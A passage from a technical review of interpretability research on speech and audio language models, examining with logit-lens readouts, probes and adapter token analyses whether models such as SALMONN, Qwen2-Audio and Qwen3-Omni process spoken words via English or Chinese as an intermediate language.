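The number of tokens also affects the odds of a chance match. The five tokens for *possible* in Phi-4-Multimodal contain roughly ten phones, whereas SALMONN often gives only one or two tokens per word. If nearly as many words matched in sound when paired with tokens from unrelated recordings, the matches would be weak evidence of English sound-alikes.

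### Does the encoder's training decide between meaning and sound?

The proposed explanation has a plausible mechanism. Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter handles each vector separately and cannot combine the beginning and end of a word, so any meaning in its output must come from the encoder. Qwen2-Audio's adapter works similarly on even shorter vectors, yet its nearest tokens include translations. This fits with the encoder having already captured some of the meaning, as the sentence searches on Whisper also suggest.

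Even so, three models are too few to isolate the effect of encoder training. Only one has an encoder without translation training, and it also differs from the others in its text model and in how much speech each adapter vector covers. The difference in language coverage is a particular problem because an encoder that was never trained on Tamil can do little more than represent its sounds. The fairest comparison would cover only English, French and Chinese. The French examples show that Phi-4-Multimodal also produces sound-alikes for a language it supports, but there are too few examples to tell how often.

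Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter, but not its encoder, on translation. It first trained the two together on about two million hours of transcribed speech, keeping the language model frozen. It then froze the encoder and trained the adapter and the language model's added parameters on several tasks, including about 30,000 hours of translation to and from English. If the adapter still represents mostly sound after this, the encoder may well be the limiting factor. The long transcription stage could also have taught the adapter to spell words in pieces, and later training may not have changed this.

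A better test would change only the encoder's training, as Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) did with English, Japanese, Chinese and German in *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?*. They trained three encoders, all with the same design as Whisper-medium, on the same 130,000 hours of speech. One learned only to transcribe, another also learned to translate into English, and the third learned to translate both into and out of English. The text model Qwen2.5-32B generated the training translations.

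They then connected each encoder to a frozen Llama 3.2 model and trained only the adapter. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter version. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100. In the intent task, the model identifies what a speaker wants from a spoken command.

| Encoder training | Japanese to English, BLEU | Chinese to English, BLEU | German to English, BLEU | German intent | English intent |
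|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 11.6 | 11.4 | 28.7 | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| With translation into English | 15.1 | 14.5 | 30.0 | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| With translation in both directions | 15.1 | 15.5 | 30.9 | 66.3% | 64.5% |

Training on translation into English helped with German commands more than with English ones. English commands improved substantially only when the encoder also had to translate English speech into other languages. So an encoder seems to capture more usable meaning in the languages it learns to translate from. Accuracy at recognising emotions in English speech hardly changed, which suggests the benefit was mainly in understanding words.

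This is good evidence for part of the hypothesis, but not for the switch from sound to meaning. Translation training also improved transcription. The character error rate for Japanese fell from 22.4% to 16.6%, even though a quarter of the non-English training data went to translation instead of transcription. So the language model may have translated better simply because it received clearer information about which words the speaker used.

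Mizumoto and Fujita measured task scores, not nearest tokens. Running the four tests on their three adapters would directly check the hypothesis that an encoder's training determines whether the nearest tokens match the speech in meaning or in sound. If the hypothesis is right, Japanese speech should produce mostly English sound-alikes with the transcription-only encoder and more English translations with the other two.

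Ògúnrèmí and colleagues revised their paper in October 2025 without changing the results, and no one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later study, by Sternberg and colleagues, covers interleaved models, which have no adapter of this kind. Yang, Chen and colleagues read adapter vectors in the same way, but only for English speech.

### English at the input is not yet an English pivot

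The adapter's output is the language model's input, so these readings don't show what the language model does with it. If the vector for *mort* lies closest to "died", the language model could keep the English form, recover the French word from other information in the vector, or convert the vector to a representation that favours neither language.

SALMONN's training could also explain the English tokens. Its adapter learned mainly from English speech paired with English text, so it learned to turn Whisper's vectors for English speech into inputs that resemble English words. If Whisper gives *mort* a vector similar to the one for "died", the adapter will produce something close to "died" for both. If this explanation is right, training the same adapter only on French speech and text should make French tokens dominate instead.

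Phi-4-Multimodal shows that English words at the input aren't necessary for a good translation. In Microsoft's tests on CoVoST2, a collection of translated speech, it scored 39.3 BLEU for translation into English, while Qwen2-Audio scored 34.8. If its adapter passes on mostly sound, its language model must identify the words and their meaning in later layers, where an English pivot could still appear.

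## Following the spoken words through the layers

Each layer of the language model changes the adapter's vectors further, and at some layers a spoken word may become readable as a written one, in the speaker's language or in English. If the model was not trained to transcribe, this is an implicit transcription.

Nearly all the research on this used English speech. If someone says "dog" and the logit lens returns "dog", the model has probably passed through text. But transcribing the word and translating it into English would both give "dog", so English recordings can't show whether the model uses English as a pivot.

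### From speech units to text and back

The most detailed evidence comes from interleaved models, which take speech units and text tokens in one sequence. Sternberg and colleagues worked mainly with a 28-layer model built on Llama 3.2 3B, and all its training speech was English. In the interleaved sequences, about 30% of the words appeared as speech units and the rest as text, so no sequence paired the sound of a word with its spelling.

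With the logit lens, speech units had a higher total probability than text tokens in layers 0 to 2. Text tokens had the higher total in layers 3 to 25, and speech units did again in layers 26 to 28, where the model has to produce its next piece of speech. The vocabulary holds far more text tokens than speech units, so text would have the higher total even if every token were equally probable. But the same three phases appeared when the researchers counted only the 200 highest-scoring tokens.

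Text tokens can lead without matching the speech, so the researchers searched the layers for each word spoken in 282 short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and in 2,100 recordings of natural speech, 300 from each of seven collections. The table gives Recall@10 at any position in any layer, with frequency-matched distractors as the control.

| Method | Synthetic prompts | Frequency control | Natural speech | Frequency control |
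|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | No figure | 71.7% | No figure |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 14.8% | 40.3% | 6.3% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 9.3% | 89.4% | 8.2% |

Sternberg and colleagues plot the logit lens control for the synthetic prompts but do not give its value. Its curve lies well below the one for the spoken words. For the latent lens, the correction for chance described earlier lowers recall to about 63% on the synthetic prompts and 36% on natural speech.

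This is strong evidence of implicit transcription in English, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Natural speech raised recall with the logit lens and lowered it with the latent lens. Recall with the latent lens ranged from 24.5% on spoken Wikipedia articles to 76.3% on VCTK, a set of short read sentences. It was higher on the two collections that had not supplied training speech than on any of the five that had, so familiar recordings do not explain the result.

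The written word is usually readable for only a few layers in a row. Recall at a single layer was highest in the later middle layers and fell sharply near the output. Of the words that reached the top 10, 37.7% stayed there for at least five layers in a row, and 17.3% for at least ten. When the word had to rank first, not just in the top 10, recall on the prompts was 37.2%.

The logit lens can also miss words that the hidden states contain. In an interleaved model built on Qwen2.5 3B, the lens found 32.9% of the words in the prompts, while the probe found 87.1%.

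### Which training produces the effect

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of the Llama-based model, each for 20,000 steps. Some started from the finished text model and others from random weights. They also varied the share of training tokens that came from interleaved sequences:

| Starting point | Training data | Interleaved share | Spoken word in top 10 | Spoken word in top 30 |
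|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 1/3 | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 2/3 | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Text model | Speech, text and interleaved | 5/6 | 2.7% | 17.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text | None | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| Text model | Speech only | None | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and interleaved | 1/3 | 2.2% | 15.6% |
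| Random weights | Speech and text | None | 5.8% | 25.3% |

The lens found a large share of the words only when a model had both text pretraining and interleaved data. Some of the low figures probably reflect chance. In the model with random weights and no interleaving, the spoken word appeared in the top 30 in 25.3% of cases, but the unspoken answer to the prompt also appeared there in 22.4%.

The drop at an interleaved share of 5/6 is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving leaves the model with too few sequences made only of speech or only of text. They trained only one model with this share, so the drop could also come from an unlucky training run. They used only the logit lens for this comparison, so a probe might still detect the words.

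The researchers then compared recall with factual knowledge. Each model processed a true statement, such as "a banana is yellow", and a false one, such as "a banana is red". It scored a point if it gave the true statement a higher probability. Models with higher recall for the spoken word tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

That correlation covers only about 14 models, judging by its reported p-value of 0.0053. Some of them started from random weights, so they had seen far less text to learn facts from. Text pretraining could therefore raise both scores even if implicit transcription didn't help a model retrieve facts.

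### Models that answer in writing

Interleaved models have to return to speech units at the end, whereas most audio-conditioned language models write their answers. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, applied the logit lens to two models of this kind, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which connects a speech encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. The 1,000 utterances came from English datasets. Billa took the top token at each position and measured the share of these tokens that occurred anywhere in the correct transcript:

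| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| 24 | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| 28 | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| 31 | 34.2% | 21.8% |

Text becomes readable in both models from about layer 20, but the columns are not directly comparable. Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but every position in Qwen2-Audio, including the written prompt. Tokens predicted within the prompt may have little to do with the recording, so they could lower Qwen2-Audio's score. This could explain some or all of the gap at layer 31, which Billa takes as a sign that Ultravox works more like a cascade.

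These figures also can't be compared with the recall of the interleaved models, because Billa measured how much of the readout belonged to the transcript, while recall measures how much of the transcript appeared in the readout. Billa's measure ignores word order and doesn't control for word frequency, so a readout full of words like "the" would score well.

Ultravox's text also doesn't exactly match the speech. For a recording that mentioned the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, the lens returned "the House of Commons in July". Layer 31 is at or next to the end of the network, where the lens shows little more than the model's prediction of the next token, and "July" is a plausible prediction after "in".

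To test how much useful content this text held, Billa then gave the layer-31 readout to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy identified the topic of news stories with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for Ultravox itself. It was only 51.3% accurate at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, about the same as guessing, while Ultravox reached 84.2%. The readout therefore preserves the subject of the speech, which a few keywords are enough to identify, much better than the exact wording, where a single missing "not" can reverse a judgement. Billa next erased this text to test whether the models need it.

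### Words present before the lens finds them

Billa also trained probes to spell out the speech, letter by letter, from the hidden states. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovered about half of the characters at layer 0, where the lens found almost nothing. It still recovered half at layer 16, but only 29% at layer 31. In Ultravox, it recovered 3% at layer 0 and 20% at layer 31.

Qwen2-Audio's language model therefore seems to receive the words in a form that a simple classifier can spell out, well before the layers where the lens can read them. Billa attributes this to cross-attention between the encoder and the language model. But Qwen2-Audio puts its speech vectors directly into the input sequence, so the encoder or the adapter is a more likely source.

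Encoder-free models also represent words early. Harwath and colleagues used a correlation method instead of a lens, comparing the audio vectors at each layer with labels for English speech sounds and words. The correlation peaked at layers 7 or 8 for sounds and at layer 9 for words. By layer 3, Gemma 4 12B had turned its raw waveform into something very close to a spectrogram, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1.

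After layer 9, the similarity to both sounds and words dropped quickly. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10 and stayed high through the rest of the network. Separate speech encoders such as HuBERT, which was in the same comparison, kept much more information about individual sounds after the peak. If the words of a sentence are hard to find in the middle of an encoder-free model, the model may already have combined them into something more general.

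A similar change appears in two models with separate encoders, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, trained probes on the average of all audio positions. In layers 0 to 6 of 28, the probes could easily identify the speaker's age group, gender and emotion, but not what an English command was asking for. At layer 7, accuracy jumped for the command and began to fall for the speaker's traits. In Kimi-Audio, the first token of the reply did not become readable with the logit lens until layer 19.

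These layers still keep some information about the sound. Billa could partly predict pitch from the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Implicit transcription is therefore better understood as adding to the hidden state than as replacing the audio.

### Partial words and sound-alikes

A word often becomes readable in stages. In Sternberg and colleagues' examples, the lens returned "why" before "white", "king" before "kingdom", and "tea" and "teach" before "teacher". "Pakistan" began as "pack", followed by "istan". For "lime", the lens first returned "lie" and ended with "line", which is wrong.

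Several of these partial words match the sound of the full word but not its spelling. "Why" sounds like the start of "white" but is spelled differently, as is "pack" for "Pakistan". "King" and "tea" are less informative because they match in both sound and spelling, and they could also be the first pieces of words that the vocabulary splits. The mistake with "lime" also fits a process based on sound, since *m* and *n* are easy to confuse. Sternberg and colleagues present these as exploratory examples and do not count how often they occur.

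If the same process operates on French speech, *mort* might pass through the English sound-alike "more" before the model identifies the word.

The order in which tokens appear could help distinguish such a sound-alike from a translation. A sound-alike should appear while the speaker is still saying the word, and change as the model receives more of it. The translation "died" shares no opening sounds with *mort*, so it should appear only once the model has enough of the recording, or enough context, to identify the word. This test suits Qwen2-Audio, which has short time steps, but not SALMONN, where one adapter vector can span the whole word.

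### Words that the speaker has not said yet

The lens can also show words before the speaker says them. In Sternberg and colleagues' synthetic prompts, the next word appeared in the lens's top 10 in 23.9% of cases. At the end of a prompt, the missing answer appeared there in 41.6% of cases. For example, "London" became readable after a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is". The researchers did not find that the spoken word consistently appeared before the prediction, so the two may overlap.

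Anticipation also occurs in a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Such a model processes one stream of audio from the user and another containing its own speech. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the logit lens to a model called PersonaPlex while it was silent and a synthetic English voice was asking a question. The words were "explain their pros and cons":

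| Word just spoken | Tokens in the middle layers | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| explain | "why", "how", "personal" | their |
| their | "own", "pro" | pros |
| pros | "and" | and |
| and | "con", "cons" | cons |

The model's text output during this time was mostly padding, so the middle layers were predicting the user's words rather than preparing to output them. Chang and colleagues show only a few examples and do not report how often the predictions were right. PersonaPlex also generates text to guide its own speech, which is another possible reason it represents speech as text.

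Across 100 questions, Chang and colleagues measured the probability that PersonaPlex's hidden states assigned to the user's next unit of audio. It was high while the user spoke and fell soon after. If the user interrupted the model's own speech, the probability stayed low for about 0.6 seconds. A researcher who looks for the first word of an interruption in the hidden states may therefore find nothing, even if the model can normally identify that word.

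Speech models can even replace a spoken word with a more likely one. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 synthetic sentences in which an unlikely word replaced a similar-sounding, more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

A search for a pivot should therefore include likely next words as well as the current one. After *il est mort à* (he died in), a model might predict a city. The top token could then be "Paris", which is spelled the same in French and English and doesn't show how the model processed *mort*.

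### Speech in languages other than English

No published study appears to have applied a lens layer by layer to a language model's audio positions when the speech was not in English. The twelve-language study by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues stops at the adapter's output. The closest layer-by-layer work is by Glazer and colleagues, who read the positions where Whisper's decoder and Qwen2-Audio produce their transcripts.

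The researchers used 100 recordings in each of six languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Chinese. At each text position, they followed the probability of the token the model eventually wrote across the layers. The average across languages stayed low until about layer 20 in both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, then rose sharply. Whisper's curves were similar for all six languages, with English slightly higher and Chinese lowest. In Qwen2-Audio, the probability rose much earlier for English and Chinese than for the other four.

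This is consistent with a pivot in Qwen2-Audio but does not establish one. Before the French token ranks first, the top tokens could be English translations, Chinese words, other French words or fragments. Qwen2-Audio may also just be less certain in languages that made up less of its training data.

Glazer and colleagues already have much of the data needed to narrow this down. They compared the top five tokens at each layer with the final token by sound and meaning. They had to identify each token's language to work out how it sounds, but they do not report how many tokens belonged to each language. Counting those labels by layer for the French, Spanish, German and Italian recordings would show whether English tokens are the most common before tokens in the final language become so. The labels would be unreliable for short tokens, which can belong to several languages.

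The comparison of meanings cannot supply the missing evidence, because it used word vectors for the language of the recording. An English translation of a French word would not reliably count as similar to it.

A separate experiment produced some English from Spanish speech. Glazer and colleagues stopped the speech encoder early and passed its unfinished vectors to the rest of the model, much as Langedijk and colleagues had done with Whisper. One recording began *Todo el día de hoy he sido atormentada* (all day today I have been tormented). Qwen2-Audio gave these outputs:

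| Last encoder layer used | Start of the output |
|---|---|
| 23 | "The person says 'Kids are talking by the door'" |
| 25 | "tudor eliot" |
| 27 | "todd elmore is a director of photography" |
| 28 | "toda la day i'm sad and lonely" |
| 29 | "toda el día de hoy es sido atormentado" |
| 32 | "Todo el día de hoy he sido atormentada" |

"Tudor eliot" and "todd elmore" are English sound-alikes of *todo el*, not translations. At layer 28, "day" matches *día* in meaning and partly in sound, and "sad" loosely fits the rest of the sentence. At layer 29, the output is Spanish with grammatical mistakes.

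The language model does not normally receive these unfinished vectors, and it may fall back on English when the input is unclear. This result therefore does not establish that the model goes from sound through English to Spanish. The sentence about kids supports the fallback explanation, since it appeared in the outputs for 390 of 400 recordings, across English, Spanish and Chinese speech. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised it from a set of recordings for emotion recognition.

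Playing French to Sternberg and colleagues' models would not settle the question either. All their training speech was in English, so the models could not have learned from it how French sounds are spelled. English sound-alikes in their middle layers could reflect that gap in training. A fairer test would use a model trained on interleaved speech and text in several languages, and search the same audio positions for the French word, English words that sound like it, and its English translation.

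## Following concepts and their languages through the middle layers

A recording of birdsong contains no spoken word, so a model cannot transcribe it. If the logit lens reliably returns "bird" for such recordings, the model has inferred a meaning from the sound. The recording also has no language, so the language of the readout comes from the model. If English were the model's only intermediate language, the readout should be in English.

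Fan and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-Omni with a mixture of speech, music and other sounds. All their written questions were in English.

### Changing only the recording

Their main control used 140 multiple-choice questions, 83 about sounds and 57 about speech. They applied the lens at the audio positions, and the lens's answer was the option whose first token reached the best rank. They ran each question with its own recording, with a mismatched recording from the same category, and with silence, keeping the text the same.

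Always choosing the most common answer position would have scored about 46%. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which gives the four positions equal weight and puts chance at 25%:

| Layers | Real recording | Mismatched recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (before 17) | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late (after 38) | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

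The readout in the middle layers depends on the sound, but only modestly. The 7.8-point advantage over mismatched recordings amounts to about 11 of the 140 questions (*p* = 0.015). The correct answer also usually ranked far from the top of the vocabulary, with a median rank of 2,297 for the real recording, 5,040 for a mismatched one and 26,241 for silence.

The accuracy gap between real recordings and silence is largest in the middle layers, and Fan and colleagues argue that the contribution of the sound is easiest to isolate there. The gap widens between the early and middle layers because accuracy with silence drops, while accuracy with real recordings hardly changes. The advantage of real recordings over mismatched ones, which fill a similar number of positions, is largest in the late layers. The control is therefore good evidence that the sound affects the readout, but weaker evidence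 that the middle layers have a special role.

The researchers attribute the accuracy with silence to the printed options. That seems unlikely, because the options come after the audio. The lens may rank some words above others for any input, which would raise accuracy if the correct answers tended to be more common words.

The researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older model with 28 layers. Again, the gap between real recordings and silence was small in the early layers and large in the middle ones.

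In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed that concept through the same older model. They used a Jacobian lens fitted to text to read the last position before the answer. At layer 24, "dog" had a median rank of 55 across 50 recordings of barking and about 53,000 across 50 other recordings.

The word "dog" also distinguished barking from other sounds when the instructions did not mention dogs and told the model to reply "ready" to every recording. In that test, a random dog recording scored higher for "dog" than a random recording of something else 87% of the time. The model therefore represents the source of a sound even when the task does not require it. But Wang and colleagues searched only for English concept words, so the Chinese word for dog might have ranked just as high.

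### Inferred meaning or missed transcription

For speech, it is harder to show that the model inferred a concept, because the speaker may have said the word. Fan and colleagues focus mostly on a recording that accompanies a question about which president was forced to resign. When they asked Qwen3-Omni to transcribe it, the model produced a nonsense fragment. Its description mentioned a president, a politician and a senator, but not Watergate, a scandal or Nixon.

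In the logit lens, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring audio positions, and "scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers. "Nixon" and "president" reached first place around the start of the middle layers, where the Chinese word for president, 总统, also appeared. The researchers interpret this as a chain of reasoning from the Watergate scandal to Nixon.

Implicit transcription is a simpler explanation. If the speaker said "Watergate scandal", "water" and "gate" would be pieces of a spoken word, much like the "pack" and "istan" that Sternberg and colleagues found for "Pakistan". A model can fail to write a transcript even though its hidden states contain the words. Fan and colleagues accept that the failed transcript does not prove that the words were never spoken. A human transcript would show whether they were, but the study does not include one.

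This is also the only recording they report in which the lens showed the answer's name at the audio positions, and they chose it as their clearest case. In a similar recording about John F. Kennedy's assassination, the model's transcript already contained "assassination" and "President John F." The lens then showed "Kennedy" in the last layers, which may only be a prediction of the next word.

Comparing recordings with text descriptions of them gives better evidence of inferred meaning. The researchers had Qwen3-Omni describe each recording without mentioning emotion, then asked it the same question twice, once with the recording and once with the description. Among 27 recordings where the two runs disagreed, the lens showed the speaker's correct role in 88.9% of the audio runs and 70.4% of the text runs. Of 39 emotional states it showed in the audio runs, 33 were missing from the text runs.

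For example, the lens returned "frustration" for a sarcastic voice, although neither the prompt nor the description contained the word. The instructions had excluded emotion from the descriptions, so the number of missing emotions is less surprising than it seems. The comparison still shows that the readout can include information that a summary of the words leaves out.

### English and Chinese words for the same sound

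The language count used 948 recordings, of which 338 were music. The researchers took the top-ranked token in each of 863,770 cells from the middle layers and counted only those that were real words. English accounted for 52.6% of these words and Chinese for 38.5%. No other language exceeded 4.3%.

The model processes the English questions after the audio, so they do not explain the share of English words. The share of Chinese words is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model works through English. The speech and the questions were in English, so the Chinese words were neither copied from the input nor early forms of the answer.

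Individual recordings show how the languages mix. These are the strongest relevant words for five sounds that Fan and colleagues selected as examples:

| Correct answer | Strongest word | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | "lions" | 19 |
| Train | "rail" | 19 |
| Music | *música* (Spanish) | 18 |
| Bird | 鸟类 (birds) | 33 |
| Whip | 鞭 (whip) | 32 |

The language can also change across layers at a single audio position. For the sound of a skateboard, one position gave the Chinese word for "rolling", then English "skate" and "skateboard", and later the Chinese word for skiing, though that word never ranked first. A model that converted the sound into English and continued from there would probably not alternate like this. However, the example is hand-picked, and the study does not report how often such changes occur.

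The researchers also found the idea of music in five languages in a single recording: English "music", Chinese 音乐, Spanish *música*, German *Musik* and Italian *musica*. They describe the words as appearing at once, and most of them ranked first. Only one token can rank first in a given cell, so the words that ranked first must have come from different positions or layers rather than from one hidden state.

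Four of the five words also have nearly the same spelling and a common origin, so a model might give them similar vectors for reasons that have little to do with a general concept of music. Water is a better example because it appeared in the Nixon recording as "water", Spanish *agua* and French *eau*, which look and sound different.

### Whether the Chinese words respond to the sound

The lens could favour common Chinese tokens whatever the recording contains. To check this, the researchers counted the recordings in which 音乐 ("music") ranked first somewhere. It did in 30% of the 338 music recordings and 6% of the 610 others, whereas a token that appeared regardless of the sound would be about equally common in both groups. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common in recordings of birdsong as elsewhere.

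This is good evidence that some Chinese readouts carry information about the sound, but it doesn't show that all of the 38.5% do, because most cells in the count may have been unrelated to the recording. In ten recordings the researchers examined, the correct concept filled between 1% and 34% of the middle-layer cells, and they note that a randomly chosen audio position often gives noise. The Chinese share among meaningful readouts could therefore be much higher or lower than 38.5%.

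A more informative count would include only cells whose top word fits the recording, in any language, and would report each layer separately. The published total combines 22 layers, so it does not show whether English usually appears before Chinese, after it or at the same depth. In the five examples above, the Chinese words were strongest in much later layers than the others, but five selected recordings are too few to establish an order.

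The total also combines speech with other sounds. English speech might yield mostly English words while music yields more Chinese ones, or the reverse. Counting the two groups separately would show how much of the English share comes from implicit transcription.

### Where the Chinese words could come from

Qwen3-Omni's developers trained it on a large amount of Chinese at more than one stage. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), they trained its audio encoder on 20 million hours of recordings. Chinese and English speech with machine-generated transcripts made up 80% of this, speech in other languages 10%, and data for tasks such as identifying sounds the remaining 10%. The encoder may therefore already link sounds to both Chinese and English words.

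The text model could also produce the Chinese words on its own, without the encoder. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* applied the logit lens to Qwen-3-8B, a text model, as it began to reason about written English questions. Manual inspection found many Chinese tokens, although shared characters make Chinese hard to distinguish from Japanese. These readings come from text rather than audio positions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

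Fan and colleagues could separate the two explanations using runs they already have. They gave the model written descriptions of the same recordings, so they could count the languages at those text positions too. If Chinese were about as common there, the text model would be the more likely source. If it were much rarer, the encoder or the joint training on audio and text would deserve more attention.

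Both explanations fit the earlier result that Baichuan-2, a text model trained mostly on Chinese, favours Chinese in its middle layers. They also fit the adapter study by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues, who found a significant share of Chinese tokens in Qwen2-Audio but not in SALMONN. An English pivot may therefore be a poor general description of speech models even if it fits SALMONN.

The language of a readout can also depend on the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. When the text model Qwen3.5-9B read a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦 (London). For 39 of 80 prompts, the most common script across the tested layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens.

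The researchers then split each word's score into contributions from features of the unembedding matrix, which are directions that many vocabulary tokens share. The same feature contributed most to "London" and to 伦敦. When the two lenses disagreed on the top word in this model, the same feature contributed most to both words 44% of the time. Two readouts in different languages can therefore partly reflect the same information.

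The plain logit lens in the Qwen3-Omni study is not fitted to any text, so it avoids this bias. But the result still makes it harder to infer the language of a computation from the language of the words the lens produces. The figures of 52.6% for English and 38.5% for Chinese describe which words lie closest to the hidden states under one method, and do not mean that the model spends those shares of its middle layers working in each language.

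### English labels for sounds in SALMONN

Wu and colleagues found a link between sounds and English words in SALMONN. They used 1,000 ten-second recordings from VGGSound, a collection with short labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello". At each layer, they measured the similarity between the hidden states for a recording and those for its written label, then subtracted the average similarity for unmatched pairs. In the intermediate layers, matching pairs were more similar than unmatched pairs were on average.

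They then applied the logit lens to the hidden states for each recording and averaged the probabilities of the words in its label. The correct label had a higher average probability than a control label, which came from the same collection but shared no words with the correct one. They regard this result as a lower bound, because a label such as "writing on blackboard with chalk" includes words like "on" that the model is unlikely to represent.

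The experiment supports the idea that sounds and their written descriptions share a space in the model. However, it compares English labels only with each other, not with labels in a second language. A recording of a duck might raise the probability of "duck" and the German word *Ente* equally, and the result would look the same.

Wu and colleagues state that they did not test whether English anchors the representation of audio. Their test for written Chinese needed a token in the input language, and the vocabulary has no token for the sound of a quack. They could still have compared the English label with its Chinese or German translations, which a test for a pivot requires. Their later experiment, which changes SALMONN's answers by adding English word vectors, also lacks a comparison with other languages.

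### When a model can name an emotion or a language

A model that converted everything into English words might lose information about the speaker's language. In *AudioLens*, Yang and colleagues tested whether three models could identify that language, the speaker's gender and emotion, and the animal making a sound. They used 500 recordings for each property. The languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

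Reading the end of the prompt and comparing only the possible labels, they measured the lens's accuracy at each layer. To summarise the depth at which each property became readable, they calculated a critical layer:

weight of layer *ℓ* = max(0, accuracy at *ℓ* − 1.2 / number of labels)

critical layer = sum of (*ℓ* × weight of *ℓ*) / sum of the weights

With eight languages, a layer counts only if its accuracy exceeds 15%, slightly above chance. Each cell below gives the critical layer, then the final layer's accuracy. All three models have 32 layers.

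| Model | Gender | Spoken language | Animal | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 / 85.0% | 26.2 / 91.5% | 27.5 / 18.7% | 28.8 / 33.5% |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 / 67.5% | 28.0 / 88.7% | 29.0 / 68.2% | 30.9 / 43.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 / 86.2% | 28.6 / 90.5% | 28.2 / 88.8% | 29.9 / 64.4% |

In every model, gender has the earliest critical layer and emotion has the latest. The critical layer is an average, so a property can become readable well before it. For example, if the lens reached its full accuracy at layer 21 and kept it through layer 32, the critical layer would be 26.5.

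Although the lens detects emotion only in late layers, probes easily identified it at the audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio in the first seven layers. Information about a voice can evidently reach the language model long before the lens can detect it at the end of a prompt.

All three models named the spoken language about 90% of the time, so processing the speech did not remove information about which language it was in. DeSTA2 provides weaker evidence because it also receives a transcript, which makes the language obvious. For the two Qwen models, the result counts against the idea that the language model receives only an English translation of the speech.

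This result does not show which language the models use internally, because a model could work entirely through English and still encode that the speaker used French. The prompts and the possible answers, such as "French" and "Korean", were also in English. When Yang and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the audio, accuracy usually fell noticeably, which suggests that the answer depended on information taken directly from the audio positions. They did not report which other words were readable at those positions.

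### A pivot with more than one language

The Chinese readouts in Qwen3-Omni are substantial evidence against a single English pivot. If the model had to pass through English words, we would not particularly expect Chinese words specific to the sound to rank first in the middle layers of an English task. The results fit better with the model representing concepts close to words in several languages, especially the two that dominated the encoder's training. The model could also be using English for some recordings and Chinese for others.

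The evidence does not cover every speech model. SALMONN was built on a more English-centred text model, and no one has made the corresponding comparison for it. The pattern may vary even within the Qwen family, since Zhang and colleagues found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5 when they tested it on text.

French speech such as *il est mort à Osaka mardi* supplies words that compete with both English and Chinese, so tests with English speech and birdsong cannot show what happens to it. The large Chinese share on English tasks does not predict which language would lead at the positions for *mort*, because a spoken French word might move the hidden states towards French in a way that birdsong does not.

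The recordings and models for such a test exist. FLEURS contains the same sentences in many languages, and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the report on a newer model in the family, includes FLEURS results in 60 of them. A researcher could play a model recordings of one sentence in several languages and count, at each layer, only the readouts that match the spoken word or its translation into English, Chinese or an unrelated language.

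If French and Korean speech produced English and Chinese translations in the same proportions, that balance would probably come from the model's training. If French speech produced mostly French words and Korean speech mostly Korean words, the model would seem to stay closer to the speaker's language than the English experiments suggest.

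## How the counting method changes the language found

To count readouts by language, as that test would require, a researcher must decide which language each token belongs to. The logit lens only gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so the researcher also needs a scoring rule to turn those probabilities into a statement such as "this layer is 44% English". Two rules can assign different languages to the same hidden state.

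### Four scoring rules

Suppose a Spanish speaker has just said *presidente*, and the lens gives these invented probabilities at one audio position after one layer:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "president" | 0.20 |
| 总统 (Chinese for "president") | 0.15 |
| *presidente* | 0.10 |
| All other tokens together | 0.55 |

The simplest rule takes the language of the top token:

language = language of the token *v* with the highest *p*(*v*)

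Here the rule gives English, and would do so whether "president" had a probability of 0.16 or 0.90. A language that came a close second at every position would get a share of zero. The language shares for Qwen3-Omni came from this rule, and those for the adapters came from a similar one based on nearest tokens.

A second rule starts from the known translations of the word and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that can begin each one:

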